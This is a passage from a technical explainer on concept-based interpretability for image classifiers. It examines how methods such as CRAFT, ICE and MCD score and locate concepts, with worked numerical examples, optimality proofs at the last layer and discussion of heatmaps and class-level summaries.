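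In the four-concept example, C-Insertion goes as follows.

| Ranking | Order | Logit after each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 5, 5.2, 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Directional derivative | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2, 5, 5.2, 1.2 | 3.35 |
| Total Sobol index | 3, 1, 2, 4 | −4, −1, 1, 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Worst possible | 3, 4, 2, 1 | −4, −3.8, −1.8, 1.2 | −2.1 |

For C-Deletion, the logit starts at 1.2. Removing concepts in order of contribution changes it to −1.8, −3.8, −4 and 0. Removing them in order of Sobol index first raises it to 5.2, because the top-ranked concept contributes negatively to the logit, and then lowers it to 2.2, 0.2 and 0.

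Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the best possible results on C-Deletion and C-Insertion at the last layer. They prove the same for C-μFidelity in a second theorem.

The proof for C-Insertion uses the fact that the logit of any set of concepts is b plus the sum of their contributions. For example, the set {1, 4} has a logit of 3.2, and swapping concept 4 for concept 2 raises it to 5 because a contribution of 2 replaces one of 0.2. Replacing a concept with one that has a larger contribution always raises the logit, so the set of n concepts with the highest logit consists of those with the n largest contributions. The best set of three therefore contains the best set of two, and so on, so a single ranking can be optimal at every step. The same argument applies to C-Deletion, since removing the concepts with the largest contributions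 leaves the smallest possible sum.

The paper derives this result from matroid theory, the general study of problems that one can solve by always taking the best remaining item. The theory is more general than needed here, since this problem only requires adding up numbers from the largest down, but it gives the same answer.

The first theorem also states that any score is optimal if concept i scores at least as high as concept j whenever it contributes at least as much. As printed, this condition is too weak because it allows concepts with different contributions to tie. VarGrad satisfies it by giving every concept zero, but these ties could be broken in any order. TCAV also satisfies it in the example, but its three tied concepts could be added in the order 4, 2, 1, which gives logits of 0.2, 2.2 and 5.2 instead of 3, 5 and 5.2. The condition works if a larger contribution must always have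 a strictly higher score, and the four estimators named in the theorem meet this stricter version.

C-μFidelity measures the correlation between the sum of the scores in a set of concepts and the loss from removing that set. At the last layer, this loss is the sum of the concepts' contributions. If the scores are the contributions, the two sums are identical and their correlation is 1. RISE scores are half the contributions plus a constant, and they also reach 1 because halving doesn't affect a correlation and the constant adds the same amount to every set. The constant does so only if all the sets are the same size, as the paper's definition specifies.

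At the last layer, C-μFidelity averaged over all sets of a given size is the correlation between the scores and the contributions across concepts, whatever the size. In the example it is 0.95 for the directional derivative and −0.59 for the total Sobol index.

### When Sobol indices go wrong

If every contribution is positive or zero, squaring the contributions doesn't change their order, so the total Sobol index ranks the concepts correctly and is as good for C-Deletion and C-Insertion as the four estimators in the theorems. If some contributions are negative, the index can rank a concept that strongly opposes the class above one that supports it, and it always ranks two opposing concepts of different strength in the wrong order. For example, with contributions of 5, −1 and −2, it ranks the third concept ahead of the second.

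NMF doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the coefficients and directions non-negative but not the classifier's weights. Strong opposing concepts are probably uncommon in typical images of a class, since CRAFT takes its concepts from images that the network assigned to that class. They may be more common in borderline images, which are often the ones that need explaining.

The signed version of the index solves the ranking problem at the last layer. In the example, its values are 0.31, 0.14, −0.55 and 0.001, which rank the concepts in the same order as their contributions. Squaring numbers and restoring their signs never changes their order, so the signed index is always optimal for C-Deletion and C-Insertion at this layer. Its C-μFidelity in the example is 0.996, slightly below 1 because squaring exaggerates the large contributions. Taking the square root before restoring the sign would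 bring it to 1, but computing uᵢcᵢ directly would be simpler.

### Choosing among the four

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion give identical numbers at the last layer, so computing time is the only reason to choose one over another. Fel and colleagues then used integrated gradients, which computes the gradient at 30 points, although it is the same at all of them. Fel's *Sparks of Explainability* restates both theorems and keeps the same setup.

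RISE is optimal only on average over all possible masks. In the example, RISE with 100 random on-off masks would rank concept 2 above concept 1 about 7% of the time, even though concept 1 contributes 3 and concept 2 contributes 2. There is no reason to use RISE at the last layer when the exact contributions are available.

Ancona and colleagues proved much of this for ordinary inputs in 2017. In their terms, a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, its scores for those inputs add up to the drop in the output when all n are set to zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT satisfy this for every n if and only if the model is linear, in which case all five are equivalent. This theorem implies the result for C-μFidelity. It also rules out the factor of ½, which would make integrated gradients differ from occlusion.

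The result also covers linear classifiers trained on top of an existing network. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines which concepts in DINO, a vision model trained without labels, matter for tasks such as estimating depth. It multiplies each concept's average activation by its alignment with the classifier's weights, which gives the average of uᵢcᵢ, and cites Fel and colleagues' proof to justify this. The proof covers a single image, but it extends to an average if one removes the same concept from every image and records the average drop, since that drop is the concept's average contribution.

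### What optimal means here

The theorems are correct, apart from the condition about ties, but they prove less than the word "optimal" suggests. Occlusion measures how much the logit drops when a concept is removed, and the tests favor scores that predict the drop from removing sets of concepts. At the last layer, the drops for individual concepts add up, so occlusion was almost certain to do best. The theorems do rule out slopes and unsigned variances as ways to predict the effect of removal, but they can't show that importance should be defined by removal.

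A concept can matter greatly by this measure without affecting the label. Suppose fur adds 3 to the logit of every dog breed. Removing it lowers the St Bernard and Newfoundland logits by 3 each, so the difference between them stays the same. To explain why one breed's logit is higher than the other's, one should apply the same formulas to this difference. It is also a sum over concepts, with (w − w′) in place of w, where w′ holds the other breed's weights.

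The theorems cover logits, not probabilities. Zhang and colleagues build ICE on the logits, which keeps their explanation linear. With two classes, the probability of a class always rises with its logit minus the other class's logit, so ranking concepts by their contributions to that difference is still optimal for C-Insertion and C-Deletion. With more classes, a concept's effect on the probability depends on which other concepts are present, and the proof no longer works.

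The score and the test must also use the same baseline. If a test replaces the St Bernard's coefficients with typical values instead of zero, the fur matters more than the head, as shown earlier. Occlusion and integrated gradients also rank the fur above the head if they use those typical values as their baseline. Gradient times input has no baseline to change, so it still ranks the head first.

The theorems also don't help to choose a concept bank. When two banks reconstruct the same activations but divide the logit differently, each set of scores is optimal for its own bank. This would be true even for a bank of random, uninterpretable directions. If NMF returns a different bank on the next run, the optimal scores will change.

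A common worry about removal tests is that the score may drop after pixels are removed only because the network has never seen such a strange image. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this worry but say it is less of a concern for linear models, where removing an input can't cause unexpected interactions. It therefore carries less weight at the last layer.

### The part of the logit outside the concepts

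All these formulas explain the logit of the rebuilt activations. If r is the residual, the real logit is

y = Σuᵢcᵢ + r · w + b

For the St Bernard, r · w is 0.6, the gap between 8.5 and 9.1. In real networks it could be much larger, because the concepts leave out far more of the activations. It could also be close to zero if the residual is nearly perpendicular to w.

Zhang and colleagues include this term in ICE's formula. In their notation, S holds the concept scores at each position, P the concept directions, W the class weights and U the residual (elsewhere in this account, U stands for the coefficients). GAP, or global average pooling, averages over positions. The logit is then

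GAP(S)PW + GAP(U)W + b

PW is the list of the cᵢ, which are ICE's exact weights. The residual has its own term, so ICE users can check how much of an image's logit the concepts leave unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest eliminating the term by using the approximate model in place of the original. The new classifier would make its predictions from activations rebuilt from the concepts, so its explanations would be exact. They report a 2–5% loss of accuracy for NMF and PCA with 30 or more concepts. That may be acceptable where accurate explanations matter more than a few correct labels, but explaining the new classifier doesn't explain the original one's mistakes.

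Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, treat the missing part as one more concept. In MCD, a concept can be a single direction, a plane or a larger subspace spanned by several directions. The method groups activations that lie in or near the same subspace, then uses PCA to find directions that span each group. The extra concept is the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the other concepts.

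Each activation vector φ then splits into one part per concept, φˡ, and a part in the complement. The relevance of each part is its dot product with the class weights, rˡ = φˡ · w. The relevances, including the complement's, add up to the logit minus the constant b, which Vielhaben and colleagues call the completeness relation. For a concept with only one direction, the relevance is the contribution that ICE computes.

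In the St Bernard example, there are four activations and three concepts, so the complement has one direction, (1, 2, −2, −1). The residual is 0.1 times this direction. The head contributes 7, the fur 1.5, the grass 0 and the complement 0.6, which adds up to 9.1. If the complement were treated as another removable part, it would rank third, ahead of the grass, and the optimality argument would still hold because the logit is still a sum.

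With NMF, the residual doesn't always match the complement. NMF doesn't allow negative coefficients, so when it sets a concept's coefficient to zero, the residual can still contain a negative amount of that concept. MCD allows negative coefficients and would count that amount as part of the concept.

For the split to be unique, the subspaces must also be linearly independent. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that any two of them meet only at zero, which isn't enough. Three different lines through the origin of a plane satisfy this assumption, yet any point in the plane can be written as a sum of points on the three lines in infinitely many ways. The problem is unlikely to come up with a few concepts in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

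A method can always make its contributions add up by assigning whatever is left to an extra term, so completeness alone doesn't show that the concepts explain much. MCD therefore has a separate score for how much of the class's weights the concepts cover:

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² ÷ ‖w‖²

where w⊥ is the part of w that lies in the complement. The St Bernard weights have a squared length of 15, of which 3.6 lies in the complement, so η is 0.76. The concepts miss 24% of the weights by this measure but only 7% of this photo's logit, because the photo has little activation in the missing direction. Another photo could have much more.

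In their main comparisons, Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts so that η reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared length of w outside the concepts. In their example of a police van, a ResNet50 relied mainly on two concepts, which showed the windows and the livery. Blue lights, buildings and tyres also counted in favour of the class, but contributed less. Only the complement, which mostly covered the background, counted against the class, so an explanation without it would have shown only evidence in favour.

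### No single best ranking at earlier layers

Fel and colleagues stress that their proof holds only at the last layer. At earlier layers, concepts can interact, and there may be no ranking that is best at every step or on every test. The function g = u₁u₂ + 0.5u₃ at (1, 1, 1) is an example.

| Order | Logit during deletion | Average | Logit during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.67 |
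| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.83 |

The order 1, 3, 2 is best for deletion, where lower is better, and worst for insertion, where higher is better. For insertion, the best single concept is 3, but the best pair is 1 and 2, so no order is best at both steps.

C-μFidelity has the same problem. When the test removes one concept at a time, Occlusion's scores of 1, 1 and 0.5 match the drops in the logit exactly, so the correlation is 1. When it removes two, the correlation falls to −1, because concepts 1 and 2 have a total score of 2 but removing them lowers the logit by only 1, while each pair that includes concept 3 has a total score of 1.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 1.5.

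Ancona and colleagues explain that this can't be avoided because an estimator gives only one number per concept, and those numbers can't represent all the ways concepts interact.

The choice then depends on how many concepts a user expects to change at once. Ancona and colleagues tested this by removing pixels from the input to a handwritten-digit classifier. Removing them in the order ranked by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had more effect. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important inputs, and integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for measuring the combined effect of many. On the much deeper Inception-V3, the gradient methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same scores because the network was close to linear.

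*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the remaining choice more generally. It expands the model's output into effects of single inputs and joint effects of several, and rewrites fourteen methods as rules for dividing these effects. Gradient times input keeps only the linear terms. The last layer has no joint effects to divide.

Stricter requirements narrow the choice of estimator but don't settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is the only path method that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same value. But when the output is the smaller of two inputs and their values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while averaging each input's contribution over both orders of adding them gives each input half. The researchers call the choice between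 these two results somewhat subjective.

To check whether the choice matters for a particular image, one can compare the sum of the occlusion scores with g(u) − g(0), the logit lost when all the concepts are removed at once. At the last layer the two are always equal. For the product function they are 2.5 and 1.5, and for the maximum of two equally strong concepts they are 0 and 1. A large gap proves that the concepts interact, but a small one could also result from interactions that cancel out.

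Staying at the last layer avoids these difficulties, but some concepts are distinct only at earlier layers. According to *CE-FAM* (2025), scores computed just before the final linear layer capture direct contributions to the prediction but miss concepts in lower layers. CE-FAM instead masks a concept at any layer and measures the change in the class score, so a concept gets a negative value if masking it raises the score. CRAFT faces the same problem when it splits an unclear concept, because the sub-concepts come from an earlier layer. The dirt under the astronaut has an exact contribution to the shovel logit at the last layer, but splitting it into soil and gravel would produce two parts whose scores depend on the estimator.

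## From scores for one image to scores for a class

The last-layer formulas give the exact contribution of the ski pants to the astronaut's "shovel" score. But someone deciding whether to trust a classifier usually wants to know what it relies on across thousands of shovel photos. That requires reducing a table of scores, with one row per image and one column per concept, to one number per concept. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against leaving this step to users, who tend to find the patterns they expect when they look through explanations one by one. A fixed rule for combining the scores avoids this problem, but any such rule loses some of the information in the table.

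### Different summaries of the same scores

Suppose a classifier labels ten photos "St Bernard", and we want to explain by how much the St Bernard logit exceeds the logit of the runner-up class in each photo. At the last layer, this lead is a sum of concept contributions plus a constant, and the weights depend on which class is the runner-up. The numbers are invented:

- The small barrel on the dog's collar contributes 10 in one photo and is absent from the other nine.
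- The ears contribute 1 in every photo.
- Long fur contributes 2 in five photos, including the one with the barrel, because the runner-up is a short-haired breed. It contributes −2 in the other five, where the runner-up has even longer fur.

A constant of 2 keeps the St Bernard ahead in all ten photos.

| Summary | Barrel | Ears | Long fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute contribution | 1 | 1 | 2 |
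| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index, averaged over photos | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Total Sobol index, variances added first | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The barrel and the ears have the same mean contribution, even though the barrel decides the classification of one photo and the ears help slightly in all of them. We can distinguish them by reporting how often each concept contributes and how much it contributes when it does. The barrel contributes 10 in 10% of the photos, and the ears contribute 1 in 100%.

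The mean for long fur is zero, although fur has the largest effect in nine of the ten photos. The mean absolute contribution shows this effect but not its direction, so it is best to report both means.

Contributions can't cancel like this if the output is a single logit at the last layer, the concepts come from NMF and the baseline is zero. In that case, the coefficients are never negative and each concept has a fixed weight, so its contribution has the same sign in every image that contains it. Contributions can cancel at earlier layers, or when the runner-up class changes from image to image.

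TCAV gives the barrel a perfect score if a barrel would help against every runner-up, because the derivative is then positive even in the nine photos without a barrel. The score of 0.5 for long fur is ambiguous, since a concept with tiny derivatives of random sign would get the same score. Kim and colleagues' t-test would probably discard long fur.

### How CRAFT combines images

CRAFT ranks the concepts of a class by their total Sobol indices, but it isn't clear how it combines the images. In the main text of the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues define the index for the whole table of coefficients U, but in the appendix they derive it for the coefficients of one image. In the software documentation, they describe a function that returns indices either for one image or for the whole dataset used in the factorization. They don't give a rule for combining images in any of these places. The simplest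 rule that fits their descriptions is to compute the indices for each image and average them, as in the fourth row of the table.

Another rule is to add up each concept's variance over all the images and divide by the total variance, as in the last row. This moves the barrel from last place to first. Averaging the indices gives every photo the same weight, however little its output varies, whereas in the sum the photo with the barrel accounts for 70% of the total variance and largely determines the ranking. Both rules are reasonable, so anyone who publishes a class ranking should state which one they used.

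Ranking concepts by their scores for a class doesn't show how often each concept matters. For "garbage truck", Fel and colleagues identify a dumpster, a truck door and a two-wheeler in CRAFT's results. The two-wheeler might matter a little in most of the pictures or a lot in a few.

One of the software's plotting functions shows five concepts for an image. By default, it orders them by their importance for the whole class, which could leave the ski pants out of the explanation for the astronaut. Another setting orders the concepts by their importance in the image itself, which is better for investigating a mistake.

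### A class score from the weights alone

MCD, the method that treats concepts as subspaces, computes its class scores from the classifier's weights and doesn't average over images at all. Vielhaben and colleagues split the class's list of weights w into one part per concept, wˡ, plus a part for the complement, just as they split the activations. The global relevance of a concept is

‖wˡ‖ ÷ ‖w‖

In the earlier St Bernard example, the weights (3, 2, 1, −1) equal 1.2 times the head direction, plus the fur direction, minus 0.2 times the grass direction, plus the complement's part. The global relevances are 0.69 for the head, 0.37 for the fur and 0.12 for the grass.

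The grass gets a positive score although a unit of it adds nothing to the logit. Its direction overlaps with the fur's, so the fur part of the weights adds 1 to the logit for each unit of grass, and the grass part subtracts 1. This can't happen when the concepts are perpendicular, but Vielhaben and colleagues found perpendicular concepts less faithful to the model. The squared relevances of perpendicular concepts add up to the completeness score η, although Vielhaben and colleagues state that the relevances themselves do.

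Global relevance doesn't depend on how often a concept occurs. A barrel could rank first for the St Bernard class even if only one St Bernard in a million wore one. Global relevance therefore helps identify what could influence the classifier, but not what usually does. Rankings from the weights and from a single photo can still agree. In the police van example, the concept for windows and livery ranked first in both.

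### Prevalence and reliability

Averages also hide the fact that a classifier may recognize different images of a class in different ways. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues therefore start from the most important concept in each image and compute two numbers for each concept:

prevalence = (images where the concept has the highest score) ÷ (all images)

reliability = (correctly classified images among those where it has the highest score) ÷ (images where it has the highest score)

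Prevalence measures how often a concept is the most important one in an image, not how often it is present. For "police van", asphalt is always present but would have a prevalence close to zero because it is hardly ever the most important concept. A concept that ranks second in importance in every image has a prevalence of zero.

In the ten St Bernard photos, the ears have a prevalence of 50%, the fur 40% and the barrel 10%. The ears come first only because we rank the concepts by signed contribution. In the five photos where the fur contributes −2, the ears rank highest with a contribution of 1. If we ranked the concepts by absolute contribution instead, the fur would have a prevalence of 90% and the ears 0%.

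If we multiply each concept's prevalence by its reliability and add up the results, we get the classifier's overall accuracy on these images. The two numbers therefore break down accuracy by top concept. They don't measure how far the logit would fall without a concept, although Fel and colleagues describe them as a decomposition of the concept's global importance.

For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of the images. The concept "pile of round, yellow objects" had a reliability of only 40%, but it was the top concept in at most the remaining 10% of images, so errors in those cases affect at most 6% of all the images. The 40% estimate may also be imprecise. If it came from ten images, four of them correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%.

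The meaning of the 40% also depends on which images the researchers included, but they don't specify this. If all the images show lemons, the network failed to recognize 60% of those in which the pile came first. If the network labeled all the images "lemon", 60% of those in which the pile came first show something else. The second reading seems more likely, because Fel and colleagues call a reliable concept "diagnostic" of its class and want to explain false positives.

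### The strategic cluster graph

To show how these strategies are distributed over a class, Fel and colleagues draw what they call a strategic cluster graph:

1. Score every concept in every image. They use NMF at the last layer and integrated gradients, so each image gets a list of k scores.
2. Reduce each list to a point on a plane with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours among the lists and arranges the points so that linked images stay close together.
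3. Colour each point according to the image's highest-scoring concept.
4. Add example pictures for each colour.

Images are close together when the same concepts contribute to their scores, even if their activations differ. Concepts that add almost nothing to the logit have almost no effect on the graph. Two St Bernard photos with the same head and fur would be in the same place even if only one had grass.

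For a ResNet50 and the class "espresso", the graph has five groups. The top concept in the largest group is the coffee in the cup. The other groups are foam and bubbles, latte art, transparent cups with foam and black liquid, and the handle of the cup. The groups for "zucchini" are zucchini growing in a garden, the flower, slices, spotted skin and stacks. A picture of slices may well contain no flower, so an average over the class would give both concepts moderate scores without showing that they belong to different pictures. Fel and colleagues published these graphs for every ImageNet class on the website Lens.

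The "lemon" graph has four groups: peel texture, wedge shapes, piles of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. Fel and colleagues use these groups to explain the network's mistakes. When the network labels an orange "lemon", they score the lemon concepts in that picture and find that peel texture scores highest, as it does for most lemons. The network also labelled a cathedral roof "lemon", which they attribute to the roof's wedge shape.

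The explanation for the orange is plausible but incomplete. Oranges have the same kind of peel, so the peel's texture probably raises the "orange" logit too. The peel might contribute very little to the difference between the two logits, and colour or shape might matter more.

The explanation for the roof has a different weakness. A concept bank for lemons probably has no direction for roofs, so the factorization has to describe the picture with lemon concepts, and one of them will always score highest. The wedge shape is a convincing explanation only if the concepts, rather than the residual, account for most of the roof's "lemon" logit.

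### Distances and close seconds

UMAP can't preserve all the distances between images. Suppose four images each rely on a different single concept, with equal scores. All four are equally far apart, but only three points on a plane can be. With 25 concepts, far more distances can be distorted. UMAP prioritizes keeping neighbours together, so the gap between two groups is a poor guide to how different their strategies are. The layout can also change with UMAP's settings and random starting point. Comparing the groups' original k scores is the way to tell whether they really differ.

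The colours also lose information, because they depend only on the top concept. A lemon that scores 3.1 for peel texture and 3.0 for wedge shape gets the same colour as one that scores 6 and 0, but a different colour from one that scores 3.0 and 3.1. The 90% figure for peel texture therefore doesn't show whether the peel was far ahead in those images or whether the wedge shape contributed almost as much. Sizing each point by the gap between its top two scores would show the difference.

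## Locating a concept in the image

CRAFT's coefficients contain no positions, so a high score for peel texture doesn't show whether the network detected that texture on the lemon or on the tablecloth under it. Drawing a heatmap for a concept requires calculating how much each pixel affects the concept's coefficient.

Pixels affect coefficients in two steps. The first half of the network, h, turns pixels into activations, and any deep-learning library can differentiate this step by backpropagation. The least-squares fit then turns activations into the non-negative coefficients u. This fit has no ready formula, so a solver improves a guess until the error stops falling.

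If negative coefficients were allowed, u could be computed directly as aV(VᵀV)⁻¹, which multiplies the activations by the pseudo-inverse of Vᵀ. The derivative of this formula is a constant matrix. Fel and colleagues reject this shortcut because it ignores the non-negativity constraint. They argue that libraries compute the pseudo-inverse by singular value decomposition, which also solves the factorization problem without the constraint. That argument concerns the choice of concept bank, which is already fixed here. Ignoring the constraint is still a problem, though, because the shortcut can give a negative coefficient to a concept that is absent under NMF, and then produce a map for it.

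### Differentiating a minimum

CRAFT instead uses the equations that hold at the minimum. For a fixed bank, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

- ū = (uVᵀ − a)V
- u ≥ 0 and ū ≥ 0
- uᵢūᵢ = 0 for every concept i

Each concept has a new number ūᵢ, called a dual variable. It is the slope of the error as uᵢ increases, which is zero if the concept is present and zero or positive if it is absent.

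The implicit function theorem gives the derivative of a solution from the equation it satisfies, without needing a formula for the solution. For example, the equation x³ + x = a has the solution x = 1 when a = 2. Near that point, the left side grows 3x² + 1 = 4 times as fast as x, so x grows a quarter as fast as a.

CRAFT collects its equations into one function F, which equals zero at the solution. The derivative of the solution with respect to the activations is then

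−(∂₁F)⁻¹∂₂F

where ∂₁F is the derivative of F with respect to the solution (the coefficients and dual variables) and ∂₂F is its derivative with respect to the activations.

With a fixed bank, one can work this out by hand. Let S be the set of concepts with positive coefficients and V_S the columns of V that belong to them. A small enough change in the activations doesn't bring in an absent concept whose dual variable is positive, since adding it would still worsen the fit. It doesn't push a present concept out either. Only the coefficients in S change, and they follow the ordinary least-squares formula for those concepts:

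∂u_S/∂a = (V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹V_Sᵀ

The derivative is zero for all other concepts. The constraint therefore affects the derivative only by deciding which concepts are in S.

### Two concepts and two activations

Suppose the bank has the directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1). An image with activations (2, 1) contains one unit of each concept, because (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). For an image with activations (1, 2), the unconstrained formula gives −1 of the first concept and 2 of the second. NMF coefficients can't be negative, so the first becomes 0 and the best fit is 1.5 of the second concept.

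| | a = (2, 1) | a = (1, 2) | a = (1, 2) with the pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Derivative of u₁ | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Derivative of u₂ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

For (1, 2), the residual is (−0.5, 0.5) and the dual variable of the first concept is 0.5, so adding that concept would increase the error, and its map is blank. The pseudo-inverse would give the same map for this concept in both images, although only one of them contains it.

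The second concept's derivative changes too, even though both images contain that concept. In the first image, an increase in the first activation goes entirely to concept 1. In the second image, concept 1 is not used, and half of the increase goes to concept 2. A concept's map therefore depends on which other concepts the image contains.

The derivative jumps where a concept's coefficient rises above zero. At (1, 1), the first coefficient and its dual variable are both zero, and the derivative is undefined. At (1.01, 1), the coefficient is only 0.01, but its derivative is (1, −1), as large as at (2, 1), so a plain gradient map could show a barely present concept as brightly as a strong one. Multiplying each activation by its derivative and adding the products avoids this problem because the sum always equals the coefficient. The sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for (2, 1) and 0.01 for (1.01, 1).

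In the St Bernard example, all three concepts are present, and the formula gives the fur coefficient as

−0.25a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₃ − 0.25a₄

With the true activations (2.1, 3.7, 1.3, 5.9), this comes to 0.5, as it should. Some of the weights are negative, even though fur's direction (0, 1, 1, 0) has no negative entries, because fur overlaps with the other two concepts. One unit of grass adds 1 to the second activation, which on its own would raise the fur coefficient by 0.5. It also adds 2 to the fourth activation, which lowers the coefficient by 0.5. These effects cancel, so the extra activation is attributed to grass and the fur coefficient doesn't change. In a heatmap, pixels that raise only the fourth activation would count against fur.

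### The solver

Fel and colleagues use a more general calculation than a single image needs. Their F covers the factorization of a whole table of activations and lets both U and V vary, so it can also show how the concept bank would respond to different activations. For 10,000 crops, 25 concepts and the 2,048 activations of a ResNet50, the two tables and their dual variables contain about 600,000 numbers, and ∂₁F would have about 360 billion entries. CRAFT avoids building this matrix by solving the linear system with conjugate gradients, which needs only products of the matrix with individual vectors. CRAFT also avoids backpropagating through every iteration of the NMF solver.

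The equations require the dual variables, and the popular scikit-learn library doesn't return these with its NMF solution. The researchers therefore wrote their own solver, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM keeps two copies of U and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust one copy to fit the activations, ignoring the ban on negative numbers but staying close to the other copy.
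2. Update the other copy, replacing negative entries with zero.
3. Add the difference between the copies to a running total, which pulls them together in the next round.

When the copies match, the solution fits the activations and has no negative entries, and the running total gives the dual variables. V is handled the same way. The solver starts from scikit-learn's solution, which makes the dual variables converge much faster.

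The implicit function theorem doesn't apply to the general version, where U and V are both free. Lengthening a direction slightly and shrinking its coefficients to match gives another solution right next to the first, so the solution isn't isolated and ∂₁F can't be inverted. Fixing V, as CRAFT does when it maps a new image, removes the problem if the directions in S are linearly independent. Most of the general method is then optional for heatmaps, because the matrix to invert has at most 25 rows and columns, and the first KKT condition gives the dual variables by multiplication once an ordinary solver has found u.

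### From activations to pixels

The chain rule connects the two steps:

∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a × ∂a/∂x

For each concept, CRAFT computes the derivative of that concept's coefficient with respect to the activations, treats the result as a fixed list of weights, and backpropagates the weighted sum of activations to the pixels. For fur, the weights are (−0.25, 0.5, 0.5, −0.25). This takes one backward pass per concept, so 25 for the whole bank. Working forwards from the pixels would take 150,528 passes, one for each input value.

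Once the coefficient has a gradient, any gradient-based attribution method can produce the map by using the coefficient in place of the class score. Integrated gradients, for example, can follow a path from a black image to the photo, and its pixel scores add up to the photo's coefficient minus the black image's. The set S may change along the path, so each point needs its own least-squares fit.

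Gradients get noisier over more layers, a drawback that Fel and colleagues hold against TCAV and that also affects gradients with respect to pixels. At the last layer, TCAV differentiates g, which is a single weighted sum, whereas a concept map differentiates h, which is nearly the whole network.

The paper's main illustration, for "chain saw", uses Grad-CAM, which avoids most of this noise by stopping at a late feature map instead of going back to the pixels. Grad-CAM averages the target's gradient over all positions in each channel of that map, then uses these averages as weights to sum the channels at each position. It sets negative sums to zero and enlarges the resulting grid to image size.

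Applied to the last feature map, Grad-CAM produces nearly the same concept maps as a much simpler method. Suppose the map has only two positions, with activations (3, 0) on the left and (1, 2) on the right. They average (2, 1), so the weights for the first concept are (1, −1) and those for the second are (0, 1), as in the table above. Now compare Grad-CAM with fitting the concepts separately at each position, as ICE does. (The Grad-CAM values leave out a constant factor that affects only the brightness.)

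| Position | Activations | Grad-CAM, concepts 1 and 2 | Separate fit, concepts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (3, 0) | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Right | (1, 2) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1.5 |

If each map is scaled to its own maximum, the two methods give identical pictures. But they can differ when one concept outweighs another in the average. If the right-hand activations were (0, 4), the average would be (1.5, 2) and the first concept's coefficient would be zero. Its Grad-CAM map would be blank, while the separate fit would still show 3 units of it on the left. A small object in front of a large background could disappear from the Grad-CAM map in this way.

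### Coefficients at each position

ICE's maps need no gradients. Zhang and colleagues rescale one concept's coefficients across all positions to run from 0 to 1, then highlight the parts of the image where the values exceed 0.5. On a ResNet50's 7 × 7 grid, each value covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so any finer outline in the heatmap comes from enlarging the grid to the size of the image.

Rescaling makes the highlights clear but removes information about strength. If it is done one image at a time, a concept whose coefficients run from 0 to 0.02 gets the same highlight as one whose coefficients run from 0 to 2. The concept activation maps in MCD, by Vielhaben and colleagues, handle this better. They show the length of the concept's part of the activations at each position, divided by the length of the longest activation vector in the image. A weak concept therefore stays dim, and readers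 can compare the maps of different concepts in the same photo.

CRAFT's released software probably uses coefficient maps as well. Fel and colleagues don't explain in the documentation how the software computes its heatmaps, but the plotting functions have no setting for an attribution method. They also strongly recommend cutting the network before the layer that averages over positions. Coefficient maps need that cut because they have to be computed while the activations still have positions, whereas implicit differentiation would work on either side of it. This evidence isn't conclusive, and the project's code page, where Fel and colleagues demonstrate extraction and scoring, leaves drawing the heatmaps to separate notebooks. Anyone who publishes maps from this software should check the code before saying that implicit differentiation produced them.

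By default, the software hides everything below the 90th percentile of a concept's heatmap. If it calculates the percentile within one image, at most about a tenth of the picture stays coloured, even when a lawn fills half of it. The coloured area then shows where the concept is strongest, but not its full extent.

### Covering parts of the input

Another way to avoid differentiation is to cover part of the image, run the masked image through h, refit the coefficients and record how much each one falls. Fel and colleagues point out that any mask-based attribution method works this way, since it only has to solve the least-squares problem for each masked image.

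Covering parts of the image isn't necessarily slower than computing the plain gradient. Covering each square of a 7 × 7 grid in turn takes 50 forward passes through h, including one for the full image, and each pass gives the coefficients of all 25 concepts. The gradient takes one forward pass and 25 backward passes, so the two methods take about the same time if a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one. The gradient gives a value for every pixel but describes only the effect of tiny changes, while covering a square measures the effect of an actual change to the image. The usual objections to masking also apply, since the covered images may be unlike those the network was trained on, and covering one square may have little effect if other squares contain the same evidence.

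COCKATIEL occludes words and clauses in this way, replacing them with zeros. Jourdan and colleagues chose occlusion for its accuracy and because they didn't want to backpropagate through a language model's attention layers, which pass information between words and are hard to interpret. Occluding whole clauses instead of single words gives a coarser map but takes fewer passes through the model.

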